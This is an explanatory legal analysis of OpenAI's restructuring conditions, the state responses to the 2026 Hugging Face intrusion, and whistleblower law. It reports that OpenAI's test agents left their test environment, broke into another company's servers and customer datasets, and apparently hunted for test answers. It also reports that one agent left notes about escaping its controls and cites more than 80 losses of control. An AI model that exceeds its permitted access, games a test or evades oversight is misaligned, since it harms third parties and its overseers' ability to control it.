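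Even a serious accident would not prove a breach of the mission-only clause. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion is good evidence that OpenAI's safety practices were poor, but it does not show that directors put investors first, since they may have made an honest mistake or not known about the problem. Proving a breach would require minutes, messages or a witness.

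OpenAI also has not published the documents that define the committee's powers: the 2024 consent, the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the agreement under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and services. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a particular decision needed the committee's approval.

California can see more, because it is entitled to the committee's contract, to regular meetings with executives and, under charity law, to documents. When the deal closed, the California Attorney General promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. The public cannot check how well he has done that either, because the meetings are private and the memorandum does not require him to report on them.

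Stockholders probably couldn't get the Safety and Security Committee's minutes either, unless OpenAI Group's directors had received copies. Delaware law lets stockholders seek the minutes of OpenAI Group's board, but the committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no stockholders. Most of what the public knows about how the committee works came out because Musk sued.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees and publication of the results. The groups could discover that a safeguard does not work, but they would also need access to the Foundation's records to learn whether the committee knew about it and approved the release anyway.

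## What did the states do after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. State attorneys general responded with a joint letter and at least three subpoenas, and California filed a lawsuit. The intrusion was the first serious test of the mission-only clause, which bars OpenAI Group's directors from considering stockholders' interests in safety decisions. But California sued under consumer protection and nuisance law, which it could have used even without the 2025 conditions.

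### The decisions behind the intrusion

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. KQED reported that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. California's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face's platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers. The agents got into five customer datasets.

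Three of OpenAI's choices raise the legal question. First, it ran the test without some of the safeguards it builds into its public models. That choice has a reasonable justification, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The other two are harder to defend. OpenAI kept testing after warning signs, and it monitored the test so loosely that it learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack.

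The attorneys general of 15 states listed some of the warning signs, drawn from press reports, in a letter to OpenAI released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's controls. They also wrote that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once.

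The California Attorney General alleges more specifically that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

### Did OpenAI's directors break the mission-only clause?

Whether anyone broke the clause could depend on whether they ignored a warning sign or missed it. Suppose an engineer had noticed in June that agents were using an outside company's computers without permission. If she had told only her manager, and he had let the testing continue, the directors would have made no decision and the clause would not have applied. If the directors had heard about it but wrongly believed that the engineers had fixed the problem, they would have been careless at worst. But they would have broken the clause if they had let testing continue because a pause would delay a launch that investors were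 waiting for.

Nothing public shows which of these is closest to what happened. But Bonta has come close to alleging a breach. In a newsletter on 22 November, he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," which is more or less what the clause is meant to prevent (quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

For that accusation to amount to a breach, California would have to show that the directors themselves made the choice. In the complaint, Bonta blames an "internal culture", which could mean the behavior of hundreds of managers rather than any particular board decision. He would also have to show that the directors wanted growth for the sake of investors. They could answer that speed served the mission.

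The Safety and Security Committee's most explicit power is to halt a model's release, but these agents escaped during internal testing. Even if the committee knew about the warning signs, it would have had to rely on its vaguer right to approve the company's actions on safety and security to intervene. OpenAI could have disputed whether that right covered an individual test.

A claim that the directors ignored warnings of illegal conduct might fit these facts better than the clause does, because breaking into other people's computers is usually illegal. No court appears to have decided whether a company commits that crime when its AI agents do it unasked. California or Delaware could bring such a claim against the Foundation's directors under their authority over charities. The state would not need to show that anyone was thinking about investors, but it would still need proof that the warnings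 reached the board.

### The letter from 15 states, and Alabama's subpoena

In a letter of 3 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Neither California nor Delaware signed the letter. The signatories did not mention the 2025 conditions, which none of them could have enforced.

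The states asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect any employee who reported unlawful or harmful activity, and stop evaluations that prompt a model to attempt advanced, complex attacks until the company could show that it could run them responsibly. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out that this last request was narrower than most coverage suggested. It covered only those evaluations, so OpenAI could have complied and still tested its models in other ways. The request was also not an order, and only a court could have forced OpenAI to stop.

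Alabama went further on its own. On 24 August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena, which OpenAI could not lawfully ignore. According to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, six of them taken almost word for word from the joint letter. Marshall asked for:

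- every document about the intrusion and the testing that led to it
- everything about how OpenAI discovered the intrusion
- a detailed description of the safety measures in place during the test
- documents about any other unauthorized access by OpenAI's models
- OpenAI's policies for safe testing, and any concerns about the lack of them

He also demanded the names of employees who had raised concerns about testing.

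Some of these records could matter for the 2025 conditions, even though Alabama has no role in those conditions. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and the board members of the OpenAI companies, so a complete response would include any report about the test that the directors or the Safety and Security Committee received. A claim under the mission-only clause would need that evidence.

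Alabama can also share what it learns with other states. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer who advises companies on state investigations, expected it to share OpenAI's responses, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*. Whether Alabama has shared anything with California or Delaware is not public.

### California and Delaware start asking questions

Before the intrusion, critics had asked Bonta to look into the 2025 conditions. While *Musk v. Altman* was producing new evidence, a coalition that included the Economic Security Project wrote to ask him to assess whether the Foundation's structure and its adherence to the memorandum gave the charity's assets enough independent oversight.

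California attorney general Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the intrusion at the start of September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not mention charity law, but that may mean little, because he was talking about the whole industry and most AI companies do not belong to a charity.

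Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. The office wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The memorandum already entitled California to timely information before its regular meetings with OpenAI executives. Either those meetings had not given Bonta the information he wanted, or he wanted it in a form he could use in court.

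Delaware followed about a month later. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Attorney General Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after the department approved the restructuring.

It is unclear whether Delaware's subpoena invokes the 2025 conditions. Jennings enforces consumer law as well as supervising charities, so she could investigate a cyberattack without them. The documents she requests would show her intentions better than the statute she cites. She would mostly want OpenAI's public statements and its records of the test for a consumer investigation. If she were enforcing the conditions, she would ask for the Safety and Security Committee's minutes, its contract with OpenAI Group and anything showing what directors knew before July.

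### California's lawsuit

California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November in the Superior Court in San Francisco, the court that the memorandum names for disputes. Bonta brought two kinds of claim.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to lie. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but failed to follow its own internal policies. Most of the evidence for that would be OpenAI's public statements and technical records.

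Bonta also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. California courts have applied this idea broadly. In 2017 an appeals court partly upheld an order that three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet. No California court appears to have decided whether AI testing can be a nuisance, and OpenAI will surely argue that a risk of future attacks is too indefinite.

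Neither the caption of the complaint nor its opening paragraphs, which summarize the state's case, mention the memorandum or charity law. News accounts describe only the two claims above. California could still use the memorandum as evidence, for example to show what OpenAI had promised about safety. But to rule on these claims, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI had deceived or endangered the public, not whether it had kept the 2025 conditions.

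The conditions might enter the case through the Foundation. Bonta treats the two defendants together as "OpenAI" in his opening paragraphs, but the Foundation does not build or test models. Its chair has testified that it makes grants while the company handles safety. If the Foundation asks the court to dismiss it from the case on that ground, California will have to explain what the Foundation did wrong. The most natural answer is that the Foundation controls the company and has a committee with authority over safety, as both sides set out in the memorandum.

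#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

The number may cover very different events. An agent that visits a forbidden website for a few seconds and an agent that takes over a company's server could each count as one loss of control. The complaint describes some serious cases besides Hugging Face, including unauthorized access to a foreign government's health database and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. These cases don't show that the remaining incidents were as serious.

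Failing to disclose an incident is not automatically deceptive either. California will need to show that a law required disclosure, or that OpenAI made a public statement that was misleading because it left the incident out. For example, the state would have a strong case if OpenAI had presented the 27 incidents as a complete list.

For the mission-only clause, when the incidents happened matters more than how many there were. Directors could plausibly have known nothing about one strange event in June. But if dozens of incidents came before the intrusion, they would have to explain why nobody told them or why they let the testing continue.

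#### Did OpenAI obstruct the investigation?

Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

He sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena. Large companies often take months to hand over documents in stages, and OpenAI might claim it was still doing so. That claim would not explain an outright refusal to describe the incidents, if California can prove that OpenAI refused.

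Of everything in the opening paragraphs, this allegation overlaps most with the memorandum. If OpenAI also withheld the details of dozens of safety incidents from its regular meetings with Bonta's office, it may have broken paragraph 18. That paragraph is much easier to enforce than the mission-only clause, because a court would only need to compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the state. Bonta's office knows what happened at the meetings, but this information isn't public.

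Bonta's lawsuit gives him another way to get the documents, because each side in a civil case can demand records from the other and question witnesses under oath. Since the Foundation is a defendant, California can ask for the Safety and Security Committee's minutes.

#### What California wants from the court

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

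The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But a court can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of deceptive messages the company had sent. Because ChatGPT has so many users, counting this way could produce an enormous penalty.

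The court orders matter more for safety than the money. A judge who ruled for California could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, tell the state promptly about each loss of control, and pay an independent monitor to check. The 2025 conditions include none of these requirements. Disobeying the judge would also be contempt of court, which breaching the memorandum is not. A consumer case could produce stronger safety terms than a year of negotiation over the restructuring did.

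#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI defended its response to the intrusion in a statement to CNBC, which Smalley (2026) quoted at length in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that California had singled it out for a problem that every leading AI developer has encountered, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. In the statement, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why it had disclosed only 27 incidents.

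OpenAI is right that the problem extends beyond its own models. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits had sued five AI developers, and the incidents they listed included some by Anthropic's models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

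Common practice may help OpenAI argue that its testing wasn't unreasonable enough to be a nuisance, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

### Why not sue under the memorandum?

In October 2025 Bonta promised to watch both OpenAI's "ongoing adherence to its charitable mission" and the safety of Californians, as quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). His lawsuit a year later is about safety, and at least its caption does not mention the charitable mission. The possible reasons that follow are inferences and do not come from Bonta or his staff.

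| Legal basis | What California would have to show | Does it reach OpenAI Group directly? | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful or unfair practice, or statements likely to mislead | Yes | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Yes | None |
| The memorandum | A broken written commitment | No, only the Foundation is a party | None |
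| Charity law | A breach of duty by the Foundation or its directors | Perhaps, if the company helped them | Usually up to $1,000 per violation, plus daily charges |

Ease of proof is probably the best explanation. To win under the mission-only clause, California would need to know what directors were thinking when they made a decision, and Bonta's complaint suggests that he did not have records of that in November. For a deception claim, he could start with what OpenAI had published. He could also bring that claim against the company that ran the tests without arguing that it was bound by an agreement it never signed.

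Penalties may have mattered too, since even a small one is more than the memorandum provides.

A simpler reason could be how Bonta's office divides its work. The lawyers named on the complaint include Nicklas Akers, who has led the office's consumer protection section, while a different section supervises charities. If the consumer lawyers ran the investigation, they would naturally have used the laws they know best. This would explain the form of the complaint without any larger strategy, but both sections work for Bonta, and he could have combined their claims.

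Bonta may also want a precedent he can use against other developers. Google and Meta have no memorandum with California, so a ruling about OpenAI's conditions would be of little use against them. A ruling that exaggerating the security of AI tests is deceptive would apply to any developer that did so. This motive fits his comment in September that he was watching the whole industry.

Bonta may also have been reluctant to bring a claim under the memorandum because it would draw attention to weaknesses in an agreement he had negotiated. If a judge found that the safety terms were too vague to enforce, or that they did not cover internal testing, critics of the restructuring could say they had been right. There is no direct evidence that this influenced him.

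California's new law on advanced AI, SB 53, may not have helped much either. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but not during a test designed to provoke that behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The law's penalties for violating a published safety framework could be relevant to Bonta's claim that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, but only if those policies were in the framework.

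### Could California still bring a charity claim?

Bonta may be saving a claim about the conditions for later. He could use the consumer case to get the minutes and messages he would need, and he has up to ten years to sue under charity law. He might not have to start a second case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so California could ask the court for permission to amend its complaint to allege that OpenAI's conduct also violated charity law.

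Waiting is risky because a party that has litigated a case to judgment usually cannot sue the same defendant again over the same wrong. California could reply that deceiving the public and neglecting a charity's mission are separate wrongs, even if both involve the same cyberattack. That is a good argument, but OpenAI would have an incentive to fight it.

A settlement is the bigger risk, since most cases of this kind end in one. OpenAI would want California to give up every claim connected to the testing incidents, including any under the memorandum or charity law. Bonta could refuse, or trade those claims for something more valuable, such as an independent monitor. If he gave them up, California could never test the mission-only clause on these facts, although Delaware still could.

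By early December 2026, the court did not appear to have ruled on any part of the case, and neither California nor Delaware appeared to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 conditions.

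## Is an employee who reports a breach to the state protected?

An employee might have messages showing what OpenAI's directors were thinking while the company kept testing its agents. The 2025 conditions do not protect her if she gives those messages to Attorney General Bonta, so she would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

Most OpenAI staff would rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. The 2025 conditions are promises to two states, and breaking them is not necessarily illegal. An engineer fired for reporting a serious breach to the official who negotiated the conditions could therefore have no remedy.

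### What section 1102.5 covers

California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from retaliating against an employee for giving information to certain recipients. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

The ban also applies when the employer only suspects that an employee has made a report or may make one. Alabama has demanded that OpenAI name employees who raised concerns about testing, and this rule could help anyone OpenAI names. The law also forbids a new employer from punishing an employee for a report she made in a previous job.

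Employees can also refuse to take part in an activity "that would result in a violation", but that part of the section does not include the reasonable-cause wording. An engineer who is mistaken about the law therefore seems to risk more by disobeying an order than by obeying and reporting it.

#### Who counts as an employee?

The section clearly covers an engineer or safety researcher on OpenAI's payroll, whether or not reporting problems is part of her job. The law firm Proskauer describes *Han v. Pfizer*, in which the drug company argued that a compliance analyst had not engaged in protected activity because his job was to identify compliance risks. The court rejected that argument, which would have given an AI company's safety team less protection than its salespeople.

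Directors are probably not employees. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood*, Justice Jenkins (2025) held that section 1102.5 did not cover an elected city treasurer, although the city paid her a salary. He quoted a legal dictionary's note that in corporation law "employee" includes an officer but not a director. That ruling did not concern company boards. In a closer case, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Whistleblower Retaliation Claim Does Not Stop Removal of Director*, a California appeals court refused to apply whistleblower protection to a nonprofit foundation board's removal of a volunteer director. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and knows more about its work than almost anyone, may therefore have less protection than a junior engineer.

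A 2013 appeals decision, *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco*, extended the section to employees who report lawbreaking by third parties connected with their employer, such as its contractors, according to a court's tentative ruling in Trellis' *Defendants' Demurrer to Amended Petition/Complaint* (2022). This matters at OpenAI because only the Foundation is a party to the memorandum, while most of the staff work for the business. An engineer at the business could be protected if she reported the Foundation's misconduct, as well as her own company's.

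The same rule partly helps the outside groups that began evaluating OpenAI's models in November 2026. METR could not punish an employee for reporting OpenAI to the state. But OpenAI is not that person's employer, so section 1102.5 would not obviously stop the company from ending METR's access to the models.

#### Who can receive the report?

Section 1102.5 covers reports to government agencies and does not limit these to agencies in California, so it appears to cover reports to Delaware Attorney General Jennings's office as well as to Bonta's. It also covers internal reports to someone with authority over the employee, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. California added these internal recipients in 2013. The section does not list journalists or advocacy groups as recipients.

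The engineer's message to Kolter may not be protected either, even though his committee depends on hearing about safety problems. He is not an employee of the company, and OpenAI could argue that he has authority over its releases but not over her. She could answer that someone who can halt a release has authority over everyone working on it. No court appears to have decided whether reports to a parent charity's director are protected. She would be safer if she also sent the message to her manager or the attorney general.

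An employee's report is protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. In 2014 an Orange County nightclub owed a bartender wages for three shifts. When she complained to the owner, he fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner already knew that he had not paid her. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). Justice Liu, writing for the court, reasoned that a second report can corroborate the first, and that workers may be more willing to come forward together.

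Under this ruling, an engineer who confirmed one of the more than 80 losses of control in Bonta's complaint would not lose protection just because Bonta's office had already heard about it.

#### What is reasonable cause?

The employee does not have to prove that anyone broke the law, but her belief that someone did must be objectively reasonable. Liu wrote that this excludes reports involving only "disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" or similar matters.

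Many disputes about AI safety look like differences of judgment from the outside. One team thinks a model needs another month of tests, another thinks it is ready, and the board sides with the second team. An engineer who wrote to Attorney General Bonta that the board had made a reckless choice would be describing a disagreement rather than a breach, even if her reasons were good.

Federal trial courts in California have also required an employee to identify a statute, rule or regulation that the conduct may have violated, according to a case-law summary from the legal research service Trellis. She does not need to have cited the right section in her email, but she will need to identify the law by the time she sues.

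### How she would prove retaliation

Employers rarely admit firing someone for talking to the state, and section 1102.6 of the Labor Code makes it easier for an employee to win without an admission. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons.

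Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, explained how this differs from the usual test. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He alleged that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color, so that Lowe's would sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, it fired Lawson for missing his performance goals.

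A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that the company's stated reason for firing him was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not need to show this. An employer with a genuine complaint about someone's work can still be liable if retaliation contributed to the firing, unless it meets the higher standard of proof.

Suppose an engineer reports a breach to Bonta, and two months later OpenAI fires her, citing missed deadlines. OpenAI would have to show convincingly that it would have fired her over the deadlines even if she had never made the report. She would not have to prove that the deadlines were an excuse. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if her manager had documented the problem before her report and had dismissed other people for similar delays.

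The timing might also help her, because section 98.6 of the Labor Code creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activity, according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Liu noted that section 98.6 incorporates section 1102.5, so the presumption should apply to her. OpenAI could still rebut it.

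Employers win some of these cases, sometimes before trial. A former Sacramento County analyst lost even under the *Lawson* test, according to SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial*. *Calif. Appeals Court Sinks Ex-Make-A-Wish CFO's Firing Suit* (Angell, 2020) reported that an executive at a local branch of the Make-A-Wish Foundation lost because he did not show that his employer had fired him for whistleblowing rather than for making rude comments and shirking work.

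An employee who wins can recover damages and may get her legal fees. The employer also owes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which has gone to the employee since 2024. The penalty is trivial for OpenAI, but damages could be much larger if the company fired someone shortly before millions of dollars of her stock vested. An employer that proves it would have fired her anyway does not have to pay her legal fees either, according to Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*.

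An employee can sue, or she can complain to the Labor Commissioner within a year of the retaliation. The commissioner can take an employer to court, as happened in the nightclub case.

### Why a broken condition is not enough

Section 1102.5 covers statutes, rules and regulations but does not mention contracts, corporate charters or company policies. The California memorandum is probably a contract, and the mission-only clause is a term in a charter. Breaching either could give somebody a claim against OpenAI without violating any statute.

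No court appears to have treated a written agreement with the attorney general as a state "rule" under section 1102.5. An engineer could argue that it is one, since California courts interpret the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees. But "rule or regulation" normally means a standard that an agency adopts for everyone in some category, and Bonta negotiated this agreement with a single charity. The Delaware statement is even less like a rule, because it announced a decision about one transaction.

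Her better option is to show that the conduct that broke the condition also broke a law. She might do that in several ways, some much stronger than others.

#### Deceiving the public

The Unfair Competition Law, a California statute, prohibits statements that are likely to mislead people. Suppose OpenAI announces that its Safety and Security Committee approved a new model when the company never asked the committee. Skipping the committee would violate the memorandum, but the false announcement would probably violate the statute, so an employee who reported the announcement would have a strong claim to protection.

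*Lawson* offers some support. The trial court accepted that Lawson's efforts to stop a paint scheme that cheated a retailer were enough for a basic case of retaliation. The state Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision.

Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit gives employees another argument that their belief was reasonable, because it alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its tests violated this same statute. He may lose, but it would still be hard for OpenAI to claim that no reasonable engineer could have believed the same thing.

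This route depends on the breach contradicting a public statement. OpenAI has never published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so breaching a detail in that contract might not contradict anything the public has heard.

#### Misleading the attorney general

OpenAI stated in the memorandum that the information it had given the California Attorney General was "true and accurate in all material respects". If an employee knew that some of it was false, she could cite California's Civil Code, which makes a person liable for deliberately deceiving someone into acting to their own injury or risk. Under the code, deceit includes making a promise with no intention of keeping it. That would cover a condition OpenAI never meant to honor, though it would be difficult to prove what executives intended in October 2025.

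The argument for protection is much stronger when the state uses its formal powers. Lying under oath is perjury, and deliberately hiding documents about to be produced in an official investigation is also a crime. An engineer who saw a manager delete test logs after Bonta's September subpoena would almost certainly be protected if she reported it.

The quarterly meetings are a less clear case. Executives who answered every question truthfully but left out an incident nobody asked about might have broken their promise to supply timely information without legally deceiving anyone. No court appears to have ruled on a whistleblower claim about information given under an agreement like this one.

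#### Neglecting the charity's purpose

The Supervision Act, under which Bonta oversees charities, is also a statute. According to the memorandum's summary, it makes him responsible for "ensuring compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation". An engineer who had read that could reasonably think a Foundation board was violating the act if it ignored its mission.

OpenAI would reply that the act gives the attorney general responsibilities but does not make every departure from a charity's purpose a violation. Much of the law on charitable trusts comes from court decisions. The employee could then cite section 5142 of the Corporations Code, which the federal judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit applied to OpenAI's nonprofit. But that section provides a way to enforce the duty to follow a charity's purpose, and OpenAI could argue that the duty is still judge-made.

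The argument would work best for a report about money, such as Foundation funds that went to a director's own business. It is weaker for a report that the Foundation failed to use its power over the company, because that depends on the untested theory that the power is a charitable asset.

#### Breaching a fiduciary duty

This is probably the weakest of the four arguments. The duties of the Foundation's directors come largely from Delaware court decisions, and section 1102.5 does not mention judge-made law. The Make-A-Wish case does little to clarify whether a report about a charity's management qualifies, because the executive lost on the question of why he was fired.

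The balancing requirement in section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law is a statutory duty for OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI might object that "state statute" in a California law means a California statute, although that law does not say so. Even without that objection, the safe harbor protects so many decisions that an employee would rarely have good reason to think the directors had broken the duty.

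#### Reporting something else

An employee may be better protected if she reports a suspected crime instead of a breach of the conditions. If she had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents were using an outside company's computers without permission, she could have reported suspected computer crime. The law is unsettled on whether a company commits that crime when its agents break in without being told to, but she would have needed only reasonable cause to believe it did. Her protection would have rested on the computer crime law, and her letter could still have told the state that the Safety and Security Committee never heard about the intrusions, giving Bonta the evidence he needed about the conditions.

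### Delaware's narrower law

Someone who writes to Jennings might expect Delaware's own whistleblower act to apply, but it covers fewer kinds of wrongdoing. Under the Delaware Code's *Whistleblowers' Protection* chapter, a violation is a serious departure from either:

- a standard that protects people from health, safety or environmental hazards, implemented under a Delaware, local or federal law
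- a financial management or accounting standard that protects people from fraud or the misuse of funds, implemented under such a law or under the employer's own rules

The act also covers violations of Delaware's campaign finance law.

The act covers breaches of an employer's own rules only when those rules set financial standards. If OpenAI departed seriously from its internal accounting manual, the act would protect an employee who reported it. To be protected for reporting an equally serious departure from the company's internal safety framework, she would have to show that the framework implemented a Delaware or federal law, so California's SB 53 would not count. This is an odd result for a company with a safety mission, but Delaware did not write the act with such companies in mind.

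In Delaware, the employee must also prove that her report was the "primary basis" for the retaliation, whereas in California it only has to have contributed. If a Delaware court found that OpenAI had fired her mostly for missed deadlines and partly for her report, she would lose.

The act's protections are otherwise broad. It covers independent contractors and protects reports to statewide elected officials, so a letter to Jennings clearly qualifies. An employee has three years to sue, and a court can order the company to reinstate her. She can also report internally, but a written report is safer because she would need clear and convincing evidence to prove she made a spoken one.

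It is unclear whether the act protects an engineer in San Francisco. It does not mention people who work outside Delaware, and employment disputes tend to follow the law of the place where the employee works, not the state where the employer is incorporated. The act lets an employee sue in the county where the violation happened, where she lives, or where the employer resides or has its principal place of business. An engineer who lives and works in California for a company based there could use this provision only by arguing that a corporation "resides" where it is incorporated.

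An employee in California might not lose much if her claim under Delaware's whistleblower act failed. California's law also protects a report to Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, and it covers more violations and is easier to win under. The Delaware act would matter more to an employee who worked in Delaware.

### Four reports to the state

Delaware's act would probably not protect an employee who made any of the following reports, even if it applied in California, because none involves a financial standard or a safety standard clearly based on Delaware or federal law. The last column therefore refers to section 1102.5. In each case the employee writes to California's attorney general, who is a valid recipient.

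| What the employee reports | Duty that OpenAI may have broken | Law she could point to | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release decided on revenue grounds over a safety objection | The mission-only clause | Charity law, or perhaps section 365(a) | Weak |
| False test results given to the Safety and Security Committee | The committee's rights to information and approval | The Civil Code's rules on deceit | Fairly good, but untested |
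| A charter change without 21 days' notice | Paragraph 19 of the memorandum | A state regulation on notices | Uncertain |
| A departure from a voluntary safety framework, and nothing else | A company policy | None | Very weak |

#### A release decided on revenue grounds

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI Group's safety team asks for another month to test whether a model helps people break into computer networks. The board discusses the risk to the public but releases the model anyway, because it thinks a delay would upset investors before a funding round. An engineer sends the minutes of the board's meeting to California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

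The minutes show that the directors weighed the public's interests against the stockholders' in a safety decision. This is good evidence that they broke the mission-only clause, but also that they obeyed section 365(a). Only a breach of the statute counts under section 1102.5, so the more carefully the directors balanced safety against profit, the weaker the engineer's protection, even though the breach of the charter is clearer.

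The employee could argue that the nine people who sit on both boards had neglected the charity's purpose. That argument is respectable, but no court has accepted it. OpenAI would call her report a disagreement over a discretionary decision, which is almost the same wording the California Supreme Court used.

The outcome could change if OpenAI had told customers that the tests were complete. She could then report the company for making a misleading statement to the public, with the minutes as proof that it knew the tests were incomplete.

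#### False information for the committee

In this case the model broke into the test network in 12 of 40 attempts, but a manager tells the committee that it succeeded in two. The committee approves the release, and the engineer who ran the test writes to Bonta.

The engineer is reporting a false statement of fact, so OpenAI could not easily describe it as a difference of opinion. The manager deceived the Foundation into giving up its chance to stop a release, which exposed the charity to legal and financial risk. That resembles deceit under the Civil Code. OpenAI could argue that the Foundation suffered no injury, especially if nothing went wrong after the release. But the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, and she has the original results to support it.

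She could also confront the manager who changed the numbers. He has authority over her, and after the nightclub case it doesn't matter that he already knows what he did. Kolter could act on the information fastest, but his status as a recipient is the least certain.

If the manager had asked her to write the false report herself and she had refused, section 1102.5 would protect her only if the report would actually have resulted in a violation, so the question of the Foundation's injury would matter more.

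#### A charter change without notice

Suppose OpenAI Group's stockholders approve a new charter that lets investors other than the Foundation choose two of the directors. The Foundation consents without giving California the required 21 days' notice, and a member of the legal staff reports the breach to the state.

This breach would be easy to prove, but it is a breach of contract. The best link to a law is the memorandum's requirement that the Foundation give notice "pursuant to Title 11 of the California Code of Regulations, section 328", because section 1102.5 covers reports of noncompliance with a state regulation. OpenAI would answer that the memorandum cites the regulation for how to deliver notice, and that the duty to give notice comes only from the contract.

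OpenAI may well be right about that, but the employee could still win. A court would ask whether someone in her position could reasonably believe that the missing notice broke the regulation, and the document OpenAI signed mentions the two together. The court might be less forgiving if she were a lawyer.

California also requires charities to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before they dispose of substantially all their assets. The statute would be hard to apply here, because it was written for charities incorporated in California and a change in voting rights is not obviously a disposal of assets.

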